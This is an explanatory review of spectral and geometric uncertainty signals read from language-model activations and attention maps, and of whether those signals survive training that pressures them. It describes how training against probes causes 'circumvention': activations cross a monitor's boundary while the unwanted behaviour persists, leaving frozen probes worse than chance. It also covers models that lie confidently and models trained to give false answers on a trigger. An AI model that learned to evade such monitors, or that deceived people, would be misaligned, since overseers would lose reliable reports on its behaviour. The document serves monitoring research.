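# Do Uncertainty Signals in a Language Model's Activation Geometry Survive Training Against Them?

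## What are these signals, and what would it mean for one to survive?

A large language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it computes a vector of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers, usually a few dozen, revises that vector, and the last layer turns it into probabilities for the next token. The vector at one token and one layer is called an *activation*, or hidden state. Activations carry information that the finished text may not show, and researchers have tried to read from them whether the model has a settled answer to a question or is uncertain. Such readings take little compute, and many need no outside source of facts to use. But they depend on the model's weights, which developers keep changing. A reading that tracked uncertainty before a round of training may track something else afterwards, especially if the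 training rewarded the model for a better reading.

### Activations and what reads them

The activations at one layer for an answer of $m$ tokens form a matrix with one row per token. Each row is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A *geometric measure* is any score based on where these $m$ points lie or what shape they form, such as how far apart they are or how far they lie from a boundary. A *spectral measure* is a geometric measure computed from eigenvalues or singular values. The eigenvalues are usually those of the Gram matrix, the $m$-by-$m$ table of inner products between every pair of rows. Each eigenvalue is the amount of the points' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The singular values of the original matrix are the square roots of these eigenvalues. Some spectral measures use attention weights instead of activations;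 these weights set how much each token draws on earlier ones.

Suppose an answer has four tokens. If their activations all point the same way, one eigenvalue accounts for the whole total and the answer uses one direction. If the activations are perpendicular and equally long, there are four equal eigenvalues and the answer uses four directions. For cases between these two, the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of the total gives an effective number of directions. Shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, for example, give about 2.6. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) treats a number of this kind, computed from a set of embedding vectors, as a count of the distinct meanings among them.

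The hypothesis behind most of these measures is that uncertainty makes activations more diffuse. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) examines two such spectral scores, computed on the activations of a single answer. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compares many questions about one subject. For each question, it subtracts the activation of a paraphrase that omits the identifying name, then tests whether the differences point in similar directions. The differences clustered for Harry Potter, which the models had learned about, and scattered for invented authors, which they could not have. The entropy of the Gram eigenvalues was higher for the invented authors in all ten models. Each row of that matrix represents a question, so "diffuse" here refers to spread across questions rather than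 across the tokens of one answer.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on labelled activations, for instance to distinguish activations from answers marked true and answers marked false. A linear probe consists of a direction $w$ and an offset $b$. Its score for an activation $h$, $w \cdot h + b$, shows which side of a flat boundary $h$ is on and, up to scale, how far it is from that boundary. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) interpret a probe's output as the model's uncertainty about a claim. However, the probe learned to predict unsupported claims from labels produced by another model, which checked the claims by web search, so its connection to uncertainty is an interpretation.

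The usual measure for all these detectors is AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank negative cases above positive ones. The score depends on which cases are compared. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates comparisons across questions, where a probe can do well just by recognising hard questions, from comparisons between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, where recognising hard questions doesn't help.

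### Uncertainty, error, hallucination and deception

Here, a model is uncertain when it lacks a settled answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, as when several replies are equally good. For example, a model asked to name any river in France could give many different answers without lacking any knowledge.

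An error is a wrong answer, whatever went on inside the model. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe it as a guess made under uncertainty, and say it persists because most tests score guessing above admitting ignorance. A good uncertainty signal would catch hallucinations of that kind, but models also hallucinate with high certainty. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, first checked which facts each of three models could reliably produce, then found harmless-looking prompts that made the same model get them wrong. Between 9 and 43 percent of these hallucinations despite knowledge came with high certainty. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that detectors that read hidden states do significantly worse on hallucinations that draw on the model's associations with the subject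 than on those that do not.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts an error as recoverable if some rewording of the question elicits the right answer, and as confabulation if none of the tested rewordings does. These labels depend on which rewordings are tested, so trying one more can move an error from confabulation to recoverable.

To deceive, a model must state something that conflicts with what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, so a model can be honest and wrong. It can also lie without any uncertainty. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate how likely their own answers were to be correct. On one set of scenarios, instructing Qwen3-32B to state a falsehood lowered its rating by 0.813 on a scale from 0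 to 1. A model can give its stated answer a low rating and still be sure of the right one. However, some models trained to give false answers in response to a trigger rated those answers as probably true. These ratings are self-reports, not activations, but the distinction between lying and uncertainty also applies to probes. A probe that detects lies does not necessarily detect uncertainty, and most experiments on training pressure used probes for deception, harmfulness or reward hacking (collecting reward by unintended means), so applying their results to uncertainty is an inference.

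### Three grades of pressure

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example answers. Preference training raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the other; direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers, and a reward determines which become more likely. GRPO, a variant that recurs in the experiments discussed here, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

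All of these can run without anyone computing an internal uncertainty score. Training that ignores the signal in this way is the mildest form of pressure, but the signal may still change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in reinforcement learning: rewarding successful attempts concentrates the model's output probabilities, which reduces exploration, and training then reinforces an even narrower set of behaviours. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) measured the expected effect, a steady fall in the entropy of the first token's distribution. Both papers concern output probabilities. It is plausible that activations contract too, but neither paper establishes this.

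Pressure rises when the score itself enters the training objective, and how it enters makes a large difference. Let $c$ be the score of a sampled answer $\tau$, treated as a cost, and let $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces that answer. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the gradient, the direction in which the cost changes with the weights, into two parts. In simplified form:

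$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[c] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, c\big]$$

The $\log \pi_\theta$ term changes which answers the model gives. The $\nabla_\theta c$ term changes the score a given answer receives without changing its text.

When a *detached score* is used as a reward, its gradient has only the $\log \pi_\theta$ part. No gradient passes through the activations, so the model improves its score by writing different text. Prasad and colleagues also read the reward from the activations of the original model rather than the one in training. The reward need not come from a probe. *Silence the Judge* (2026) compares several rewards computed from hidden states, including a literally geometric one that scores each sampled answer by how close its hidden state lies to the centre of its group. Fel and colleagues point out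 that if the score comes from the model in training, the model's activations still shift from one update to the next, even when the score is detached.

Using an *attached score* as a loss brings in the $\nabla_\theta c$ part, so training can lower the score by moving the activations directly, without changing what the model writes. Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used a loss that pushes every answer token's activation across a probe's boundary until it clears a margin. When they kept the probe fixed, the activations crossed the boundary but much of the unwanted behaviour remained. This outcome is called *circumvention*, meaning that the score improves but what it was meant to track does not. Fel and colleagues prefer this word to "obfuscation", which suggests an intent to conceal, because the gradient only lowers the loss.

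### Five levels of survival

A *frozen reader* is a probe or score whose direction, layer and threshold are fixed before training and reused unchanged afterward. A *refitted reader* is a probe or threshold fitted again on the trained model's activations. The two can give very different results after training. In one run by Fel and colleagues with an attached harmfulness score, the frozen probe ended at an AUROC of 0.30, worse than guessing, while refitted linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. Whether the signal survived that run therefore depends on which kind of reader is used.

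For this reason, Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring, ordered by how much of the original detector may change. They wrote the levels for linear probes, so the right-hand column below gives inferred counterparts for spectral measures, which have no trained direction.

| Level | Trained linear probe | Spectral measure (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Same direction, same layer | Same formula, layer, sign and threshold |
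| L2 | New linear probe, same layer | Same formula and layer, new threshold or sign |
| L3 | New nonlinear probe, same layer | New function of the eigenvalues, same layer |
| L4 | New probe at another layer | Any such score at another layer |
| L5 | Another model reads the input or output | Another model's activations on the same text |

L5 is different in kind, because success there shows nothing about what the trained model still represents.

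A measure that uses no direction still has a layer, a sign, a threshold and a formula that may need refitting. Yeats and colleagues found that the first three can vary within one unchanged model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, when only the subject or the type of fault changes. Their hidden score, which grows with the volume that an answer's activations span, separated badly wrong multiplication answers from right ones best at layer 30, with an AUROC of 0.92. On historical dates it worked best at layer 16, with an AUROC of 0.69. The sign flipped when an arithmetic answer repeated itself with contradictory numbers. The AUROC was then 0.00, so the score ranked every incoherent answer as *less* suspicious than the correct ones. No single threshold worked well across subjects either. With arithmetic, history and a word-counting task pooled, the AUROC for wrong answers fell to 0.57, because typical scores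 differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. The best formula can also differ between models. *Geometry of Reason* (2026), which works with attention weights, found that the spectral feature that best marked valid proofs in Mistral-7B was not the one that worked best in Llama models.

If a change of subject can do this, a change of weights presumably can too. AUROC will not always reveal it, since adding the same amount to every score preserves the ranking but makes a fixed alarm threshold unreliable. Picking the layer, sign and threshold afresh on the trained model, and testing on the same data, has the opposite problem of finding survival too often. Peleg and colleagues chose, for each measure, the layer that best separated known from unknown, and they note that effect sizes would be lower if the layer were chosen without labels.

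A probe can still work after *representation drift*, a change in how a model encodes the same content. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that frozen probes for unsafe requests stayed about as accurate after ordinary further training in four model families, and that the angle between the old and new directions poorly predicted whether a probe still worked. *Represented but misread* (2026) found a limit that may matter more for uncertainty. Frozen probes for authorship carried over well at the positions of the text itself, but training reorganised the information at the position where the answer forms.

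Refitting a probe also requires labels, which are harder to keep accurate for uncertainty than for most targets. Libon and colleagues could refit their probes on the same labelled examples throughout because a harmful answer stays harmful however the model changes. But after training, a model may be able to answer questions it couldn't answer before, and the old uncertainty labels for those questions would then be wrong. A probe refitted on the old labels may learn to identify the questions rather than the model's uncertainty.

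### One falling score, three explanations

Suppose a model's answers to a few hundred obscure history questions use an average of 12 effective directions before training and 8 after. These numbers are invented, but this kind of change is common.

The uncertainty score may have fallen because the model learned answers to questions it was previously uncertain about. If so, accuracy on those questions should rise, and the remaining wrong answers should still tend to score higher than the right ones.

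Alternatively, the doubt may still be there but no longer affect the score. A related failure occurs with a score computed from output probabilities. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) reports a comparison in which a method that rewards a model for its own certainty ended with the highest certainty and the lowest accuracy of all the methods tested. With an internal score, the doubt might persist at another layer or along directions that the formula gives little weight. A reader at L2, L3 or L4 might then recover it.

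The third possibility is that training has shifted the measure's scale. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions and looked at the part of the activations most involved in prediction. The number of directions there ranged from 2 to 18 in the base models and from 4 to 8 in the tuned ones, and it fell in seven of the eight pairs, though nobody had trained against it. Output measures can also shift without being trained against, and they can move in either direction. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), two of them fell almost everywhere after instruction tuning, while another could fall or rise depending on the task. If every answer in the history example lost four directions, whether right or wrong, the old threshold would falsely indicate a drop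 in doubt, but the ranking would be as good as before and a new threshold would fix the measure.

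## How are the signals computed?

Spectral measures differ mainly in what each row of the matrix represents and in how much weight the formula gives to the smallest eigenvalues or singular values. A row may represent one of several answers to the same question, or one token of a single answer. Distance measures compare each activation with the weights used to pick the next token, so they don't need eigenvalues.

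### Across several sampled answers

EigenScore measures how far a model's answers to one question disagree, but it compares activations instead of words. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, sampled $K = 10$ answers per question and kept one activation from each: the last token's, at the middle layer. The score is

$$E \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

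where $\Sigma$ is the $K$-by-$K$ table of inner products between the answers' activations, $\alpha = 0.001$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$. Chen and colleagues call $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix, which is slightly misleading. Before taking inner products, their formula subtracts from each activation the mean of its own coordinates, not the average answer, so whatever the answers have in common stays in. If all ten activations were identical, one eigenvalue would be large and the other nine would sit at the floor of 0.001, whose natural logarithm is −6.9.

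That is also why the score should rise with uncertainty. When uncertainty is low, the ten answers have the same meaning, their activations are nearly parallel, and most eigenvalues are close to the floor. As the answers start to differ in meaning, their activations point in different directions and raise more of the eigenvalues. Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason, which is that the log determinant of the covariance matrix determines the entropy of normally distributed data up to a constant.

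The reasoning has two gaps. Aleatoric uncertainty can raise the score, since a question with many good answers gets varied replies, and a model that makes the same mistake ten times gets a low score. Chen and colleagues suspected that extreme activation values encourage the second failure, so they clipped the highest and lowest 0.2 percent of each neuron's recent values. On LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, clipping raised the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.804 on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. Comparing the answers' wording gave 0.748 on CoQA, and perplexity, which reflects the average log probability of the answer's tokens, gave 0.641. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, perplexity did slightly better than EigenScore (0.836 against 0.827).

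EigenScore has done less well on newer models. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors under one protocol. Averaged over its question-answering datasets, EigenScore reached 0.620 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.645 on Llama-3.2-3B, and about 0.60 on two Qwen3 models. Perplexity scored higher on all four, with 0.760 on Llama-3.1-8B. However, the setup also differed from the earlier tests. Li and colleagues drew five answers instead of ten, used a higher sampling temperature (which makes sampling more random), and by default averaged the activations over an answer's tokens. Chen and colleagues had found that the last token's activation worked better than an average.

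Effective rank takes nearly the same input and condenses it differently. As *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* defines it, the measure divides each singular value $\sigma_i$ by their sum and takes the exponential of the entropy:

$$\mathrm{erank} \;=\; \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

With ten answers, effective rank lies between 1 and 10. It should rise with uncertainty for the same reason EigenScore does. Effective rank is easier to interpret, but the two perform almost identically on Llama-2-7b-chat. Averaged over four question-answering datasets, effective rank reached an AUROC of 0.764 and EigenScore 0.762.

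Sampling takes up nearly all the computing time for both measures. Generating ten answers and computing either score took 9.5 seconds per question, about as long as the generation alone. The sampling temperature also matters a good deal. On Mistral-7B, the best variant of effective rank averaged 0.777 at a temperature of 1.0, but 0.677 at 0.1, where the answers hardly vary, and 0.644 at 2.0, where randomness dominates. This dependence suggests a weakness under training. Judging from the formulas rather than from measurements, both scores should fall if reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, even if the model encodes each answer exactly as before.

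*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* describes an attempt to use effective rank on a single answer by computing it over every three consecutive layers and averaging the results. The values stayed close to 1.9 whatever the answer, and the AUROC was about 0.57. According to the paper, the randomness of generation obscures missing knowledge in any one answer, so only a comparison of several answers reveals it. The proof of this relies on assumptions about how layers amplify noise, and the measures below all depend on its conclusion being too pessimistic.

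### Within one answer

Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, wanted a score for one given answer from a single pass through the model. Their *hidden score* uses the same mean log eigenvalue as EigenScore, but each row of the matrix is now a token:

$$\mathrm{HS} \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\log\det G \;=\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\lambda_i$$

Here $G$ is the Gram matrix of the activations at one layer, and $m$ is the number of tokens, including prompt tokens in the original version. Dividing by $m$ is meant to remove the dependence on length.

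Sriramanan and colleagues justify the score by observing that a model that hallucinates an answer will often produce the true one if asked again. They reason that the model must therefore be sensitive to the falsehood, and that its activations should differ between true and false text. This argument doesn't predict which kind of text should score higher. Their detector flags text with high scores as hallucinated, which fits Yeats and colleagues' interpretation that hallucinated text spans a larger volume.

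Two properties of the formula matter if you reuse it after training. The score depends on scale, so if training made every activation 10 percent longer without changing any angle, the score would rise by 0.19. It also has no lower bound. When two tokens have nearly the same activation, the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero and its logarithm approaches minus infinity. The same happens to any text with more tokens than the activations have dimensions, because some eigenvalues must then be exactly zero. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes a variant that centres the hidden states first and averages the logarithms of the singular values.

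Computing the hidden score requires a finished text, one forward pass and one matrix decomposition. Sriramanan and colleagues report speeds up to 45 and 450 times those of other methods. The model that reads the text need not be the one that generated it, so they also propose scoring a closed model's answers with an open model. Using a separate model puts the method at L5 in the scheme of Fel and colleagues, the level at which another model does the reading.

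*Matrix entropy* starts from the same Gram matrix but first divides each eigenvalue by their total:

$$q_i \;=\; \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_m}, \qquad \mathrm{ME} \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \log\frac{1}{q_i}$$

Yeats and colleagues took matrix entropy from research on how much information different layers carry, and note that nobody had used it specifically to detect hallucinations. They expected it to behave like the hidden score, since it also grows as the activations spread out. The division removes the dependence on scale but not on length, because the entropy of $m$ shares can be as high as $\log m$, so a long answer can reach a higher score than a short one. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, matrix entropy matched the hidden score's AUROC of 0.92 for badly wrong multiplication answers, but its AUROC was only 0.56 for wrong historical dates.

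The *D-Score* of Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, simply counts directions. It orders the singular values of the activation matrix from largest to smallest and counts those that are not too far below the first:

$$D_\tau \;=\; \#\Big\{\, i : \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i} \le \tau \Big\}, \qquad \tau > 1$$

With a tolerance $\tau$ of 10, for instance, a direction counts if its singular value is at least a tenth of the largest. The paper's introduction reverses the inequality, but the formal definition and the proofs use the form above. Rescaling all the activations by the same factor doesn't change which directions count, because only the ratios between singular values matter.

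Raimondi and colleagues expect the count to rise when a text contradicts something the model represents, because the activations then have to encode both the claim and traces of counter-evidence or doubt. If those traces occupy $q$ new directions, perpendicular to the old ones and strong enough to exceed the tolerance, the count provably rises by at least $q$. Real activations will seldom meet these conditions exactly, and Raimondi and colleagues list the ways the idea can fail. The model may hold no information against the claim, the trace may be too weak, or the text may be long and varied enough to use many directions without any conflict.

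They tested the D-Score on FAVA-Annotation, a set of model outputs in which people have marked the errors, and on the summaries in RAGTruth, where an error is a claim that the source document does not support. The D-Score beat the hidden score in all six comparisons. The widest gap was for Llama-3-8B on FAVA-Annotation, with an AUROC of 0.670 against 0.571. For Llama-2-7B, it was 0.629 against 0.584. On the RAGTruth summaries, the AUROCs ranged from 0.573 to 0.615, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. These numbers come from the best layer for each model, so a layer fixed in advance would probably do a little worse. Because three models scored the same annotated texts, most of the evidence comes from models reading answers they didn't write rather than producing their own.

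Raimondi and colleagues also asked each model whether the texts contained hallucinations, then dropped the hallucinated texts that the model had failed to flag. On Llama-3-8B, the D-Score's AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725 on the remaining 118 texts, as expected if the score detects conflicts that the model can recognise. But the hidden score's AUROC rose by a similar amount, from 0.571 to 0.622, so the result supports spectral spread in general more than it supports counting directions.

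The D-Score can also take little compute. The count includes only singular values above the cut-off, so an iterative method can find the largest ones in turn and stop at the first one below the cut-off, without the full decomposition that would find them all.

### A worked example

Let three activations have a Gram matrix with eigenvalues 4, 1 and 0.01. The matching singular values are 2, 1 and 0.1.

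The hidden score is the mean natural log of the eigenvalues, $(1.39 + 0 - 4.61)/3 = -1.07$. Matrix entropy is the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of their total. The shares are 79.8, 20.0 and 0.2 percent, so the matrix entropy is 0.51. Effective rank uses the singular values' shares instead, which are 64.5, 32.3 and 3.2 percent. Their entropy is 0.76, and its exponential, the effective rank, is 2.14. For the D-Score, the largest singular value divided by each of the three gives ratios of 1, 2 and 20, so the count is 2 with a tolerance of 10 and 3 with a tolerance of 30.

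The third direction accounts for only 0.2 percent of the activations' total squared length. Removing it shows how much each measure depended on it:

| Measure | Three directions | Smallest one removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log eigenvalue | −1.07 | 0.69 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Effective rank | 2.14 | 1.89 |
| D-Score, tolerance 10 | 2 | 2 |
| D-Score, tolerance 30 | 3 | 2 |

The mean log changes more than any other measure, and in the opposite direction. It depends on the smallest eigenvalue more than on the other two together, because halving an eigenvalue lowers its logarithm by the same amount whether it falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.02 to 0.01. The third direction, which has the smallest eigenvalue, barely affects matrix entropy. Its effect on effective rank is in between, because taking square roots raises the smallest value's share from 0.2 to 3.2 percent. The D-Score counts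 the direction fully or not at all, depending on the tolerance.

EigenScore adds a constant, 0.001, to each eigenvalue, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Here the constant changes the mean log from −1.07 to −1.04. If the smallest eigenvalue were zero, the hidden score would be minus infinity, but EigenScore would be about −1.84.

The exponential of matrix entropy is also an effective number of directions, but in this example it equals 1.67 rather than 2.14 because it uses the eigenvalues' shares instead of the singular values'. Two papers can therefore report "effective" dimensions for the same activations that differ by about a quarter. For a training experiment, the difference in weighting matters more than the names, because a penalty on the mean log would act mostly on directions that carry almost none of the activations' length.

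### On attention maps

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. For each head, an attention map records how strongly every token draws on itself and on each earlier token. The weights in a row are positive and add up to 1. No token can draw on a later one, so everything above the diagonal is zero, and for a matrix of that shape the determinant is just the product of the diagonal entries. The *attention score*, which Sriramanan and colleagues introduced as the log determinant of these maps, therefore reduces to an average over $n$ heads and $m$ tokens:

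$$\mathrm{AS} \;=\; \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log A^{i}_{jj}$$

where $A^{i}_{jj}$ is the weight that token $j$ gives to itself in head $i$. So for all its spectral ancestry, the score measures how much tokens attend to themselves.

Researchers disagree on whether uncertainty should raise or lower the self-attention score. Yeats and colleagues associate hallucination with a higher score. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* interprets strong self-attention as a sign that the model is building coherently on its previous inference, and weaker self-attention as a possible sign of hallucination. Both readings sound plausible, which suggests that neither follows from a firm theory of self-attention. The reported accuracy also varies. Yeats and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.75 on wrong historical dates, using layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.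 Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, tested the score on three models and six question-answering datasets and got between 0.49 and 0.59, at best a little better than guessing.

Binkowski and colleagues proposed treating the attention map as a network instead, with tokens as nodes and attention weights as links. Hallucinations, they hypothesised, arise when a bottleneck disturbs the flow of information through this network. Graph theorists often look for bottlenecks in the eigenvalues of the *Laplacian*, a matrix formed by subtracting the link weights from a diagonal matrix of each node's total. In the version used here, the total for token $i$ is the attention it receives, averaged over the tokens that can attend to it. The resulting matrix is again triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries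 and need no decomposition:

$$\lambda_i \;=\; (\text{average attention that token } i \text{ receives}) \;-\; (\text{attention that token } i \text{ gives itself})$$

The method takes the largest of these eigenvalues, up to 100 per head, from every head in every layer. It compresses them to 512 numbers and trains a logistic regression on them, using answers that another model has marked as right or wrong. Binkowski and colleagues first checked only whether the eigenvalues differed between hallucinated and correct answers, without predicting which would have higher values. The classifier learns from the labels whether a higher value of each feature points to a hallucination or a correct answer. This makes it a probe on spectral features, and like any other probe, it can become outdated as the model is trained further.

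On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.889, compared with 0.532 for the attention score. Binkowski and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier on the log determinants of the attention maps, entering each head separately, and it reached 0.842. Most of the gain over the attention score therefore came from using labels and keeping the heads separate, and only the last 0.047 came from the Laplacian.

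*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the Laplacian features more simply. An attention sink is a token that attracts a large share of the attention from later tokens. The average attention a token receives is essentially its sink score, so the Laplacian features encode how strong the sinks are, with self-attention subtracted. If that is right, the features may reflect a few heavily attended tokens more than they reflect bottlenecks.

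A different construction gives eigenvalues that do depend on the whole network. Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, averages the heads of each layer and makes the map symmetric, so that the link from one token to another has the same weight in both directions. The eigenvalues then require a full decomposition, with a cost that grows with the cube of the text's length. For texts of up to 512 tokens the whole procedure takes about 0.4 seconds. Khazem describes the eigenvalues with formulas from physics. One of them, the partition function, is

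$$Z(\beta) \;=\; \sum_k e^{-\beta\lambda_k}$$

The smallest eigenvalues dominate the sum when $\beta$ is large, while all of them contribute when it is small. Each layer has 90 features, which consist of several such quantities computed at 20 values of $\beta$ and a measure of how the eigenvalues are spaced.

A logistic regression on these features averaged an AUROC of 0.763 across six models and six datasets. In the same comparison, the features of Binkowski and colleagues averaged 0.698, and four graph measures from *Geometry of Reason* averaged 0.739. On one dataset, training on only 100 labelled answers gave 0.84, close to the 0.86 from the full set. Khazem also applied a classifier trained on Llama-3-8B to five other models without retraining and found averages of 0.82 to 0.85 on each dataset. These are strangely higher than the 0.763 average for classifiers trained and tested on the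 same model, so the result needs replication before it is treated as evidence that such classifiers still work after a model's weights change.

Khazem's second detector trains no classifier. It relies on the fact that neighbouring eigenvalues of large random symmetric matrices tend to be spaced apart, whereas unrelated numbers often cluster. Attention that mixes information across the whole text should produce spaced eigenvalues, and attention confined to small neighbourhoods should produce clustered ones. The score is the deviation from the random-matrix pattern, and it averaged 0.71. Hallucinated answers deviated more on open questions, but correct solutions deviated more on the two mathematics datasets. The method therefore still needs enough labelled answers from each task to determine whether a higher score indicates a hallucination or a correct answer.

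### By distance to the output weights

The last family of signals uses the model's final layer, which converts activations into token scores. This layer holds a weight vector $w_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each weight vector by the last activation $z$ and may add a constant $b_v$ to get the token's *logit*, its raw score before conversion to a probability. A language model can therefore be viewed as a classifier with more than 100,000 classes, one for each token. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) borrowed two methods from research on image classifiers for detecting pictures that belong to none of the classifier's classes. A classifier forced to label such a picture resembles a language model forced to answer a question whose answer it hasn't learned.

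The first, NCI, measures how well the activation lines up with the weights of the leading token $\hat{c}$:

$$s_{\mathrm{NCI}} \;=\; \frac{w_{\hat{c}}\cdot(z-\mu)}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert}$$

In the original method, $\mu$ is the average activation over the training data. Developers seldom publish that data, so Liu and colleagues replaced the average with the point where the logits differ least from one another. In a model without the constants $b_v$, that point is zero, and NCI becomes the leading logit divided by the length of the activation. This version did better with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.661, against 0.628 when the average was estimated from the test's own training questions.

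fDBD asks how far the activation would have to move before another token took the lead. For an alternative token $c$, the distance to the boundary is

$$\tilde{D}(z,c) \;=\; \frac{\big|(w_{\hat{c}}-w_c)\cdot z + (b_{\hat{c}}-b_c)\big|}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}}-w_c\rVert}$$

The score divides this by $\lVert z-\mu\rVert$ and averages over the $k$ most likely alternatives. For both measures, the answer's score is the average over its tokens. Uncertainty should lower both, because the activation of an uncertain model points less clearly towards any one token and lies closer to the boundaries between tokens. The other activation measures should rise with uncertainty, so it is easy to get the sign wrong when comparing them with these two.

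Both scores are closely related to output probabilities, since the numerator of fDBD is the gap between two logits, but the division makes them respond differently to changes in scale. In a model without constants, doubling the length of $z$ would make the output probabilities far more extreme without changing either score. Doubling all the output weights would double NCI but not change fDBD. Real training changes angles as well as lengths, so these results don't guarantee that either score will remain stable, but fDBD is at least unaffected when a model becomes more confident in the simplest way, by scaling up $z$ or the output weights.

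On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with $k$ chosen using training questions, fDBD scored 0.692 on CommonsenseQA and 0.764 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. NCI scored 0.661 and 0.763, and perplexity 0.632 and 0.696. Results on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct were similar or slightly better. Varying $k$ from one alternative to the whole vocabulary kept the CommonsenseQA score between 0.682 and 0.692. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers span only a few tokens. The detectors barely slowed generation, which took 31.9 milliseconds per token without a detector, 32.5 with NCI and 32.7 with fDBD.

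### What each measure needs

Papers often describe these scores as training-free, and most are, but they all need labelled examples to set an alarm threshold. Several need more labelled examples to choose a layer, a tolerance or a sign. A frozen reader includes all of these choices, plus the number of samples and the temperature for measures that sample several answers.

| Measure | Answers per question | Labels, apart from the threshold | Layer | Expected change with uncertainty |
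|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 10 | None | Middle | Rises |
| Effective rank | 10 | None | Middle | Rises |
| Hidden score | 1 | To choose the layer | One, chosen | Rises |
| Matrix entropy | 1 | To choose the layer | One, chosen | Rises |
| D-Score | 1 | To choose the layer and tolerance | One, chosen | Rises |
| Attention score | 1 | To choose the layer and sign | One, or all combined | Disputed |
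| Laplacian eigenvalues | 1 | To train a classifier | All | Learned from labels |
| Khazem's 90 features per layer | 1 | To train a classifier | All | Learned from labels |
| Khazem's spacing score | 1 | To set the sign for each task | All, averaged | Depends on the task |
| NCI | 1 | None | Last | Falls |
| fDBD | 1 | To choose $k$, if restricted | Last | Falls |

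## What do the signals measure before any training against them?

If a score partly tracks the subject of a question or the length of an answer, training can change the score without changing the model's uncertainty. So it helps to know what these scores track before any training against them. Results depend a good deal on where the scored text comes from. Some experiments have the model read prewritten true and false answers, while others score answers the model wrote itself.

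### Five faults in one template

Yeats and colleagues ran the most controlled test of spectral scores. They wrote 550 questions with numerical answers: 400 on multiplication, 70 on the dates of historical events and 80 on counting a repeated word. Every answer restated the question and gave a number. They then introduced five kinds of fault into the answers, each at three levels of severity. They changed the number, inserted a word of doubt, answered a different question, repeated the answer with contradictory numbers, or cut the answer short. They ran each finished text through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and computed three scores at every layer.

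The table gives the AUROC for the most severe version of each fault, with the three subjects pooled and the best layer chosen for each entry.

| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Inserted modifier | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
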